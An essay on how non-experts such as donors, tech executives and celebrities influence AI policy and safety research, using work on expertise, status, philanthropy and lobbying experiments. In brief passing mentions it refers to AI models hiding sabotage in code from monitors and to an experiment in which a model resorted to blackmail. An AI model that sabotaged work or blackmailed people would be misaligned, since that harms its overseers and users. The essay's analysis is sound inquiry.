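# Non-expert influence on AI policy and AI safety research, and how it can be corrected

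## Who counts as a non-expert, and what influence means

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. AI policy covers the laws, standards and public spending that governments use to respond to these systems. Specialists do most of the research and draft much of the policy. But investors, company executives, philanthropists, celebrities, clergy and heads of state also affect which dangers get attention and which projects get money, and many of them have never worked on the questions they help decide.

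Non-experts do not all want the same things. Some rich donors have for years funded work on the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Other rich people, several with large stakes in AI companies, fund campaigns against regulation. People mostly complain about non-experts whose goals they dislike, so the term needs a definition that does not depend on which side someone is on.

### Expertise is relative to a question

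A non-expert is someone without tested knowledge of the particular question at issue, whatever else they know. A heart surgeon, for example, is a non-expert on bridges.

"Tested" is harder to define. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans give an account of it that starts from their own field, in which researchers live among scientists to study them. They noticed that such a researcher starts with no expertise in the science and may, with effort, acquire *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss the science competently with the people who work in it. Very few go on to acquire *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work and add to it.

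Interactional expertise is harder to acquire than it sounds. Collins spent nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists before he passed a test in which judges compared his written answers with a physicist's, and the test excluded mathematical questions. For people who claim this expertise without such a test, *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) suggests checking how long they have spent in conversation with the researchers at the centre of the field, and whether they know, without needing an explanation, which published papers those researchers take seriously. Having a strong view or a lot to lose does not count. The paper gives the example of parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism, and who had a great deal at stake but no expertise on vaccine safety.

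For Collins and Evans, formal qualifications hardly matter in deciding who is an expert. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, fallout contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, in north-west England. The local farmers knew a great deal about how sheep graze and how rainwater moves on those hills, but government scientists were reluctant to listen to them. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts without diplomas, and they count scientists outside their own specialism as ordinary citizens. They also use a thought experiment to separate wealth from expertise. Suppose that a group of London financiers had bought the farms just before the explosion and kept the farmers on as managers. Collins and Evans point out that the financiers would have gained an owner's rights without gaining any of the farmers' knowledge of sheep.

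A reviewer of their later book objected in American Scientist that this scheme makes sense when one specialty plainly owns a problem, but fits less well when many specialties contend for it. AI safety is contested in this way, since machine-learning researchers, security engineers, lawyers and economists all have a claim to it. The best answer is probably to narrow the question. There are no identifiable experts on whether AI is dangerous, but there are experts on whether a particular monitoring method catches a model that is hiding sabotage in its code, because people have built such methods and watched them fail. This approach has limits. Specialists are better informed than everyone else about the chance of a catastrophe twenty years from now, but nobody has a track record on that question, so their expertise hasn't been tested in the same way.

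### Some hard cases

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to the leading AI developers in enormous quantities. *Nem látja a világvégét a mesterséges intelligencia miatt az Nvidia vezére* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Origo, reports that in September 2026 he argued that safety is an engineering problem and not a legal one, that AI needs no new body of law, and that a responsible company slows down and tests when it has doubts. (In June, according to Fortune (2026), he had accepted a need for some government regulation and safety standards.) Huang is an expert on chips and on running a very large engineering company, but he is a non-expert on whether existing law would deter a careless developer, which is a question for people who study liability and regulation. He also has a conflict of interest, a stake that could bias his judgment. This is separate from being a non-expert, since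 a specialist in liability law who owned Nvidia shares would also have a conflict of interest.

Suppose a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, predicts that AI will put half of all office workers out of a job. The prize is some evidence that the winner can forecast what machines will be able to do, but none that they can forecast hiring, wages and demand, which the prediction also depends on. Expertise can also become outdated, even within a person's own field. Collins and Evans give the example of Peter Duesberg and the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis, whose outdated expertise lent credibility to a disastrous decision about AIDS drugs in South Africa.

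A self-taught researcher in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue what people intend, may be like the Cumbrian farmers. She is a contributory expert, even without a degree, if other researchers reproduce and build on her experiments, but she may not be if she has only read and commented on research. Her expertise on alignment does not extend to what Congress should do about it.

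The donor with years of reading and a large staff is the most difficult case. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) uses "primary source knowledge" to mean what an outsider can learn from the journals without belonging to the specialty. An outsider can learn a lot this way and still go badly wrong. *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies* (Weinel, 2009) describes how the president of South Africa used dictionaries to work through papers on AZT, a drug that reduces the transmission of HIV from mothers to babies. Mbeki told parliament that, according to a large scientific literature, the drug was a danger to health. Weinel thinks Mbeki struggled less with the vocabulary than with knowing which papers to believe, because scientists work that out largely by talking to each other at conferences and workshops. His advisers did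 not correct him either, as about 16 of the 33 members of his AIDS panel were dissidents who denied that HIV causes AIDS or that the drugs work. A South African scientist told Weinel that these were roughly all the dissidents there were.

A donor can do better than Mbeki by spending years in conversation with researchers, which is how people acquire interactional expertise, although researchers who hope for a grant may be less frank. Hiring expert staff doesn't make the donor an expert, since Collins and Evans hold that a person can send a proxy to represent an interest but not to exercise a skill. Experts therefore make the funding decisions only if the donor lets expert staff choose the projects and doesn't overrule them.

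Last, a religious leader says that letting a machine choose whom to kill offends human dignity. His theological training gives that statement authority among believers. To everyone else, he is a citizen with a moral view and a very large audience, and whether he is an expert is irrelevant because experts could not check his claim. His expertise would matter if he added that current systems cannot tell soldiers from civilians, which experts could check.

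### Questions of fact and questions of value

The difference between the religious leader's two statements matters for every other case. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, divide public decisions about technology into a technical phase, about how the world is, and a political phase, about preferences and priorities. The phases are two aspects of the same decision and need not happen in sequence. Only relevant knowledge or experience entitles a person to a say in the technical phase, while being a citizen or having a stake is enough for the political phase.

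Experts can have authority on technical questions, such as whether a safety test will work, but no one has expert authority over other citizens on political questions, such as how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a system is to fail and still have no special standing on whether faster medical progress is worth that risk.

Collins and his co-authors illustrate the split with an invented example. Physicists have rejected claims to have detected strong gravitational waves. Suppose it turned out that such waves, if they existed, would cause cancer in people who live near power lines. That would not change the probability that the waves exist, but it might change how small a probability a government should act on.

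Real disputes mix technical and political questions, and speakers often present one as the other. Huang's statement that safety is an engineering matter sounds technical, but it also implies a view about who should bear the loss when the engineering fails. Mbeki went further and presented a political choice as the result of a controversy that did not exist among the relevant scientists. Collins and colleagues propose that a government in such cases may disregard expert advice but may not misstate how much the experts agree.

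They put funders and philanthropists in the political phase, because money changes the direction of research but doesn't make anyone's conclusions correct. They also put agenda-setting there, meaning influence over which questions get attention rather than how researchers answer them. Treating a problem as one of public health rather than economics changes which experts seem relevant before any expert has spoken.

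This gives donors a partial defence. Research priorities, meaning how money, people and attention are divided among topics, depend partly on what one cares about, and a donor who puts future generations first is not making a factual mistake. But priorities also depend on which dangers are likely and which lines of research could work, and donors need experts to judge this. Collins and colleagues also accept that, in principle, every citizen should take part in framing a problem when the framing affects everyone, so a billionaire's values should count no more than any other citizen's, despite the difference in wealth.

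### Three channels and three places of decision

Governments, research funders and AI companies make most of the decisions about AI risk. Governments make law and spend public money, public and private funders choose research projects, and companies decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Non-experts influence all three through status, funding and media access.

Status is the esteem a person enjoys, which others often take as a sign of knowledge. Huang attended a meeting on AI that King Charles held in September 2026. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Huang's view that lawmakers should regulate products and should not treat AI like social media. Nobody regards the King as an authority on AI, but a royal event gives attendees' remarks more prominence than a trade conference would. A seat on the US President's science council can have a similar effect.

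Funding works more slowly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on grants and nonprofits to persuade leading institutions to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. The money helped train people who now work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two of those donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in the AI company Anthropic. On the other side, Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back super PACs, US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

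Media access is the ability to reach a large audience, and it can be bought. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. It also paid for a collaboration with an established creator, which drew 1.6 million views. View counts depend little on knowledge of the subject. The YouTuber Drew Spartz told a newspaper that his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views.

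### Influence as a difference

None of these figures measures influence, which is the difference a person makes to a decision compared with what would have happened without that person. If a billionaire's call to the committee chair raises a bill's chance of passing from 40 to 55 per cent, the influence is 15 percentage points, even if the bill fails. Influence can also be negative, as when an unpopular backer drives votes away. Suppose two donors each pay half the cost of a laboratory, and either would have paid for all of it if the other had declined. Neither donor alone made a difference to whether the laboratory exists, but together they did. It is therefore often more sensible to assess the influence of a group of donors than that of one donor.

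Nobody can observe what would have happened without someone's influence, so people count what they can see, such as meetings, dollars and followers. A meeting is evidence of access, the chance to be heard by a decision-maker, but it may not change the decision. In December 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Trump and, separately, a group of Republican senators. He opposed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to restrict exports of advanced chips, and lawmakers dropped it from the annual defence bill. The headline of TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* credits him with the result. He may deserve the credit, but lawmakers might also have dropped the proposal because it was already short of votes. At least one senator, John Kennedy, distrusted Huang as a source, saying that his financial stake made him an unsuitable adviser on China, according to The Business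 Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*.

Fame and spending are no better as measures of influence. ControlAI sponsored an episode of a science show by the YouTube star Hank Green that drew 1.8 million views. Green told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. The sponsorship reached his audience, but the view count doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

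Sometimes an estimate of the missing comparison does exist. Weinel cites an estimate that about 35,000 South African babies contracted HIV between 2000 and 2005 because the government delayed introducing the drugs. Attributing those infections to Mbeki, rather than just to the delay, also requires assuming that another president would have acted sooner.

The same step is missing when each camp in the AI debate accuses the other of being led by billionaires. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces his figure of more than $1 billion to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. Supporters of regulation say much the same about the industry's super PACs. Neither charge shows that the other side is wrong. The writer Matthew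 Adelstein told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people agree is no argument against a risk, and Origo says that Nvidia's profits do not in themselves refute Huang.

To show that donors made Americans distrust AI, Sacks would need to estimate what Americans would think if the donors had kept their money. He offered a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy, so the gap may have other causes. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, also found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. That would be an odd result if the donors' campaign had caused the distrust.

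## Why status and money can outweigh knowledge, and when that is a fault

Officials and legislators usually can't check a technical claim themselves, so they judge the person who makes it. Rank, wealth and fame are much easier to see than knowledge, and sociologists and philosophers have described several ways this leads people to trust the wrong speaker. Money can also affect decisions even when no one is mistaken about whom to trust.

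### Reading competence from status

In a study of American bomber crews in the 1950s, pilots influenced their group's decisions more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners. Pilots had more influence even when they were wrong, and even on a task unrelated to flying, making up a story. *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1971) set out to explain this and a dozen or so similar findings.

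In Berger and colleagues' account, people value one level of a trait such as rank, occupation or education above another. They expect particular abilities from those who have the valued level, and also credit them with some general merit, such as being smart. When two people who differ in one such trait work on a problem with a right answer, they notice the difference and treat it as relevant to the problem unless they already believe it isn't. Berger and colleagues call this the "burden of proof" process, because the difference counts until someone shows that it is irrelevant. Each person then expects better work from the partner with higher status. They ask that partner for opinions more often, judge the answers more kindly and give way more readily in a disagreement.

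One of the experiments they report, by a researcher named Moore, tested the burden-of-proof step. Moore asked 85 junior-college students to judge whether large patterns of small black and white rectangles contained more black or more white. The patterns were so evenly balanced that students were about as likely to give one answer as the other. Each student answered, saw what was supposedly a partner's answer, and answered again. Moore told 45 of them that the partner came from a high school and 40 that the partner came from Stanford. The students who thought their partner came from a high school kept their first answer more often. Moore also told about half of each group that better-educated people did better at this task, but this made no significant difference, apparently because the students already assumed it.

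These students were strangers who knew only one thing about each other, whereas an official who meets a billionaire knows much more about them. People can also learn that a kind of status has nothing to do with an ability, which is why they don't pick basketball teams by academic rank. But success in technology investing is harder to separate from an understanding of AI, partly because successful technology investors do know something about technology.

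Status also affects whose work people notice. The sociologist Robert Merton's 1968 paper *The Matthew Effect in Science* drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown scientists too little for comparable work. Merton named the pattern after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who have much receive more. He trusted the laureates on this because they benefited from the pattern and had no grievance.

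Merton thought the pattern was useful because scientists can't read everything, so they look out for people whose earlier work was good. One study he cites found that a chemist reads about 0.5 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. The pattern becomes a fault when scientists judge a paper by its author's name instead of reading it. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once turned down a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh because his name had come off the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning that he had written it. Merton had only anecdotes about how often this happened, but later experiments on reviewers have provided some of the missing evidence.

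Rayleigh at least earned his reputation in physics. When a newspaper prints an actor's or an investor's view of AI because of their name, readers can learn much less from that name about whether the view is worth reading.

### Experts outside their field

An achievement in one field can also make an audience trust someone in another. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) calls people "epistemic trespassers" when they are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace activism and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When researchers tested this and found no such benefits, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud. Vitamin C manufacturers paid for his campaign.

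Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions draw on several fields, and someone who has mastered only one of them should be less confident about the answer. He considers three excuses such a trespasser might give for staying confident. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but outsiders are bad at telling which fields are worthless. The second is that the trespasser already has conclusive evidence, but then it is odd that the debate continues. The third is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the new field, but psychologists have found that skills transfer less easily than people suppose, and a person whose skills do transfer still lacks the other field's evidence.

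Most AI policy questions are of this mixed kind. Whether a licensing rule would prevent a disaster depends on what AI models can do, how companies respond to penalties, and whether a regulator can hire competent staff. A machine-learning researcher who confidently predicts the rule's effect is trespassing, and so is an economist who confidently predicts what the next model will do. Ballantyne limits his paper to scholars and researchers, but *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) applies the idea to untrained people as well.

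Ballantyne objects to people reaching confident conclusions on questions outside their field, but not to their investigating those questions. Levy and Varley are more permissive in *Mind the guardrails*. They think outsiders often have the skills and evidence to justify an opinion, provided they also know whom to defer to, which Thabo Mbeki misjudged when he read up on AIDS drugs. The Noahpinion blog essay *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never settles who decides which people own which questions. If the insiders decide, they can accuse any critic of trespassing.

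Philosophers also disagree about whether giving someone too much credibility wrongs anyone. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker concentrated on people who get too little. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury disbelieves out of prejudice. She saw no comparable injustice in most cases of excess, because believing one person more doesn't require believing another less. José Medina replied in 2011 that people judge credibility by comparison, and that the jury disbelieves Robinson partly because it believes his white accusers too readily. Medina's argument is even stronger where attention is scarce. A Senate hearing has room for only a limited number of witnesses, so a celebrity who testifies takes a place someone else could have had.

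### How a layperson can choose between experts

An official who wants to avoid these mistakes has to decide which supposed experts to trust without being an expert. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with each side, their qualifications and other experts' assessments of them, signs of self-interest or bias, and their track records.

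The ways a layperson can judge an expert all have problems. Experts' arguments mostly rest on premises that a layperson can't check. A layperson can watch who answers objections, but a well-coached speaker can look better informed than a real authority. Financial interests are often easier to find out about, and they matter. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether the prediction was right. Laypeople can check claims about what next year's AI models will do in the same way, but not yet forecasts of a distant catastrophe.

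The remaining factor is the number of experts who agree, and both status and money can mislead here too. Suppose an official thinks a proposed safety measure has a 20 per cent chance of working, and an engineer who tests such measures endorses it. She endorses 80 per cent of the measures that work and 20 per cent of those that don't. Out of 100 measures like this one, 20 would work and she would endorse 16 of them. The other 80 would fail, and she would endorse 16 of those too. Her endorsement should therefore raise the official's estimate to 16 out of 32, or 50 per cent.

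Suppose the endorsement comes instead from a famous investor who is right 55 per cent of the time. He would endorse 11 of the 20 measures that work and 36 of the 80 that fail. A measure he endorses therefore has an 11 in 47 chance of working, or about 23 per cent, which is only about three percentage points higher than without his endorsement. If the official assumes from the investor's success that he is as reliable as the engineer, the estimate rises to 50 per cent, which is about 27 points too high.

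Three organisations then endorse the measure, repeating the investor's view. The official counts them as independent sources, each as reliable as the investor. The official started at odds of 1 to 4, and each endorsement multiplies the odds by 55/45, or about 1.22, so the investor and the three organisations together bring the estimate to 36 per cent. Seven endorsements in all would bring it to just over 50 per cent, about as high as the engineer's endorsement alone would. But these organisations would have repeated the investor's view whether or not the measure worked, so their endorsements add no evidence, and the estimate should have stayed at the 23 per cent it reached after the investor's endorsement.

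Goldman proves the general point with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Call the claim H and the two sources X and Y. Their joint endorsement supports H to the extent that it is more likely if H is true than if H is false, which is the ratio

[P(X endorses | H) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, H)] ÷ [P(X endorses | not H) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)].

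If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when H is true, the two terms for Y cancel, and only the support from X remains. Even a group that echoes the investor only 40 per cent of the time adds no support if it is just as likely to echo him when he is wrong as when he is right.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers do seem to provide evidence in at least one practical situation. If an organisation examined the investor's record before deciding to follow him, its support is evidence of his reliability that the official may not have had. The official learns much less from that support if the investor funds the organisation.

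Donors often choose grantees who had already reached the same view on their own, and those grantees add evidence rather than just repeat the donor's opinion. But equally well-informed people who disagree may have no funder, and an official who counts the reports they receive won't know about them.

### Lobbying as help for allies

Serlin and You (2026) note that a large body of evidence about how lobbying works fits badly with the common view that lobbyists trade campaign money for votes. They add that most research on trade policy either assumes this kind of exchange or leaves the process vague.

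Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, collected much of that evidence. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, and give them most of the campaign money too. Groups with no money for elections still get meetings. The sums also looked too small to buy much. One careful study of American farm bills implied that farm groups were buying votes for $180 each in 1985 and $130 in 1990. (This was before super PACs, so the smallness of the sums is a weaker argument now.)

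They argue instead that lobbying works as a subsidy. Legislators have to work on an issue to influence it, but they care about several issues and never have enough staff. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can offer research, speeches, draft amendments, and information about which colleagues are wavering. This help lets legislators do more to pursue their preferences without changing those preferences.

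Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 20 of them on AI. A lobbyist gives it finished research that would have taken staff ten hours. If the office keeps dividing its effort in the same proportions, it now gets 22 hours' worth of work done on AI and 88 on everything else, because staff freed from the research move to other jobs. An office that spends 60 of its 100 hours on AI would gain six hours' worth of AI work from the same research, which is why lobbyists concentrate on their strongest allies. Lobbyists get even more AI work done when the office has to put in work to use their help. If the lobbyist adds half an hour for every hour the first office spends on AI, and the office keeps spending 20, the same ten hours of help produce ten extra hours' worth of AI work instead of two. Because each hour spent on AI now yields an hour and a half of work, the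 office may also be tempted to neglect other issues.

Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind when the legislator has no strong view, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. They think this combination is fairly uncommon. They also accept that donations may get phone calls returned, but mainly by allied legislators, who feel grateful rather than bribed.

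Influence of this kind is hard to detect. If a lobbyist's help allows an ally to write a successful amendment, the ally's vote hasn't changed, so a researcher who compares votes with donations won't detect the influence. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, gives an example. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic AI risk now called Coefficient Giving, placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's forums on AI. Müller and Spielkamp regard this as a direct channel of influence. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he hardly needed persuading that AI mattered. The fellow may well have increased what his office could do, by an amount that depends on whom the office would otherwise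 have had.

A donor who knows nothing about AI can pay for real experts this way, and everything the experts tell the legislator may be true. Hall and Deardorff still see a problem, because causes with money behind them get more of legislators' work. Representation becomes unequal even though each legislator works honestly for a cause he or she believes in.

### The case against non-expert influence

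The argument against non-expert influence is roughly that decisions about AI risk go better when people who understand the risks have more say. On this view, most rich and famous people don't understand the risks, yet their money shifts research towards their own concerns even though nobody elected them.

Expert forecasts have a poor record, which weakens the case for giving experts more say. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about two decades of predictions by 284 experts on politics and economics. These were less accurate than simple extrapolations from past trends, and specialists did no better than well-informed people from other fields. Experts also have interests. Goldman points out that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to win funding, and that outsiders can hardly detect this. Safety researchers who live on grants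 have a reason to find danger, and researchers at AI companies have a reason to find it manageable. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman observes in *Expert Disagreement* (2017) that many experts haven't read the key studies and repeat what colleagues say about them.

All this is a good reason to trust experts less on long-range questions, and perhaps to trust well-read outsiders about as much. But the investor in the example is still only 55 per cent reliable, however badly the engineer does. Experts' poor record in forecasting world politics is also weak evidence about their reliability on narrower questions, such as whether a particular test catches a dangerous model.

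Outsiders sometimes see a risk before the profession does, which is the best reply to the claim that they don't understand the risks. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to measure minute traces of lead to date the Earth, warned that people were carrying far more lead than was natural. Robert Kehoe, the leading medical authority on lead, worked for the company that made the additive in leaded petrol and thought the levels were normal, but Patterson was right. In AI, philosophers and self-taught writers were warning about loss of control years before most machine-learning researchers took an interest. Noahpinion accuses Ballantyne of ignoring benefits like these.

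However, people remember Patterson because he was right, and nobody has counted the outsiders who raised false alarms. He also had measurements that other laboratories could repeat. A sensible policy would be to listen to outsiders' warnings and then have specialists test them, which is compatible with Ballantyne's view that trespassers may investigate.

Müller and Spielkamp develop the complaint about research money by criticising longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They argue that its supporters multiply a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people, so that the risk outweighs any present harm. They add that AI companies find this convenient, since worrying about extinction doesn't threaten their current business. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reasons that way, but a person can worry about extinction without counting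 future generations, because a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A more general defence of private donors is that they can pay for neglected work. Governments and companies tend to underfund research with distant or uncertain benefits, while a donor doesn't need to win votes or make a profit.

Neither the donors nor the experts were elected, and the experts' knowledge doesn't entitle them to extra say on questions of value. Excluding non-experts from those questions would exclude almost everyone. The reasonable objection is that a few non-experts have far more say than the rest.

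### Reich on the power of foundations

The political theorist Rob Reich examines that inequality in *Just Giving* (2018), where he asks whether large charitable foundations belong in a democracy. A company that makes bad products loses customers, and a politician who governs badly can lose an election, but a foundation that makes bad grants has no customers or voters to lose, and its grantees have good reason to flatter it. American law requires foundations to file a public tax return and to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, but they don't have to justify their choices to anyone. A donor's instructions can bind a foundation for ever. The public also helps pay for these gifts, because when a donor taxed at 35 per cent makes a deductible gift of $1 million, the treasury gives up $350,000 that elected representatives could have spent.

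Reich considers two defences of foundations. The first, pluralism, is that they can pay for things the majority doesn't want, so the government isn't the only judge of what benefits the public. He finds this only partly convincing, because the resulting variety reflects the tastes of the rich. He gives more weight to the second, which he calls discovery. Companies need returns fairly soon and politicians need results before the next election, but foundations can spend twenty years on an experiment that may fail. If it works, voters and their representatives can decide whether to adopt it on a larger scale.

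The discovery argument defends foundations only when they behave this way. Early grants for alignment research fit it well, since few others were paying for such work and nobody knew whether it would succeed. The argument is a poor defense of a campaign to write a donor's views into law, whether the donor wants strict rules for AI or none, because the donor is trying to settle the question that Reich leaves to the public. Donors can also spend through political committees. They get no charitable deduction for this, so the complaint about public subsidy doesn't apply, but the complaint about accountability does.

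### When influence is a fault

A person's influence on a factual question is a fault when their view counts for more than their reliability warrants, while on a question of value it is a fault when their view counts for more than other citizens' views.

On the factual side, the investor's opinion in the example should move the official's estimate by three percentage points. If it moves the estimate by 30, that is a fault, even if the measure turns out to work. An official who treats the engineer as infallible makes the same kind of mistake. In practice nobody knows these percentages exactly. Where there is no record to estimate them from, the official has to rely on the arguments, on who has a stake, and on whether the people who agree reached their views separately.

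The standard of equal weight on questions of values applies to experts as well as donors, so a scientist who wins an argument about acceptable risk because of technical standing has too much weight. But equal weight can't mean that everyone persuades the same number of people. Someone who canvasses every evening will have more effect than a neighbour who stays at home, and few people think that unfair. Differences are objectionable when they come from wealth or fame, which the neighbour couldn't match by trying harder. Applied strictly, this standard makes every large private research grant a fault to some degree, because the donor's values set the priorities. The public may still have good reason to tolerate such grants if they produce useful research that nobody else would fund.

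When a claim mixes technical judgments with value judgments, it helps to separate them before deciding whom to believe. Penn State's *Expert Judgments*, a guide to consulting experts, recommends doing this as far as possible and breaking complex judgments into simpler ones. Suppose a chief executive tells a committee that a testing rule for AI models would cost more than it is worth. He probably knows what the tests would cost his company, although he has a reason to exaggerate. He may know little about how many accidents they would prevent, so the committee should ask people who have studied such tests. His opinion on how much money or delay is worth accepting to prevent an accident should count the same as any other citizen's.

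## Experiments on legislators and the public

Experiments can estimate what would have happened without a particular influence, which counts of meetings and dollars can't do. For example, a researcher can take a couple of hundred legislative offices, tell a randomly chosen group of them that the people asking for a meeting are donors, and compare what happens. Because the group was chosen at random, the other offices show roughly what would have happened without that information. However, researchers can usually randomise only small things, like a few words in an email or the name above a message. They can't randomise a billionaire's friendship with a president or rerun a Senate vote without the billionaire's involvement.

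### Donors and meetings

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, an American liberal campaign group, sought support in Congress for a bill to ban a chemical. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, built an experiment into the campaign. The group emailed 191 offices in the House of Representatives, all of one party, and asked each for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described these members as donors, and the emails to the other 127 described them as constituents, with essentially the same wording otherwise.

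These are the most senior people the offices made available, with the numbers of offices worked out from Kalla and Broockman's percentages:

| Most senior person offered | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 3 | 5 |
| Chief of staff | 0 | 3 |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 4 | 4 |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 32 | 12 |
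| Other district staff | 16 | 7 |
| No meeting | 72 | 33 |

Offices that knew about the donations were only slightly more likely than the others to grant a meeting of any kind (48 per cent against 43), and chance could easily produce that gap. But they were much more likely to make a member of Congress or a chief of staff available (12.5 per cent against 2.4). If knowing about the donations had made no difference, a gap this large would have had a probability of 0.006. For members of Congress alone the probability was 0.07, which is weaker evidence.

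Of the 64 offices asked to meet donors, eight offered someone that senior, compared with the one or two expected at the constituents' rate. Donors very probably did get better access, but the fivefold ratio is a rough estimate because the main result depends on those eight offices.

Kalla and Broockman can't tell why the offices behaved this way. Staff may have hoped for a donation, or guessed that donors feel strongly about the issue. They may also have assumed that donors know more about policy, which would fit the status theory of Berger and colleagues, since donating to a campaign doesn't give anyone knowledge of chemistry. Better information about who the experts are would help if offices mistake donors for experts, but not if they want the money.

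The emails didn't claim that the members had donated to the legislator being contacted. Kalla and Broockman think that donors who hand over large cheques in person are unlikely to get less access than this, which is reasonable, though they didn't test it. The experiment is also a poor guide to the access that someone like Jensen Huang gets, because congressional offices already know him.

The study also doesn't show that the meetings changed any decisions. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. With so few signatures, Kalla and Broockman could conclude almost nothing about influence.

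Donors may have no such advantage where officials have less choice about whom to help. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to towns and cities in five American states and found no evidence that donors got better access. A city must by law deal with a records request whoever sends it, while a chief of staff can refuse a meeting. That could explain the different results, although city halls also differ from Congress in other ways.

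### Emails about AI

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment on what gets legislators to pay attention to AI. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, the two political scientists emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, choosing at random which version of the email each office received. Some versions told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral facts and linked to a fact sheet. A control version only described the think tank.

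An office counted as engaged if it clicked through to more material, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The Schiffs regard the two as equally effective.

Both figures are relative increases. If 100 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to the facts and 134 to the story. A click takes a second, and a junior assistant may have made it. Attending a webinar takes longer but commits nobody to a position. Legislators voting on a bill also have to consider party leaders, constituents and lobbyists, so a researcher can't infer votes from clicks.

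The experiment is better evidence about the first step of agenda-setting, getting a legislator's attention. The Schiffs found that a good story is at least as likely to do this as a fact sheet, although many people in AI policy assume that legislators facing a technical subject want technical information above all. The finding is useful to celebrities and campaigners. But every version of the message came from the same think tank, so the experiment doesn't show whether legislators would respond as readily to a celebrity.

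Legislators engaged equally with emails that stressed economic and international competition and emails that stressed social and ethical effects. Schiff and Schiff wrote in a later article for the London School of Economics that this was true regardless of party. Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, as did legislators in states that hadn't yet passed a law on AI.

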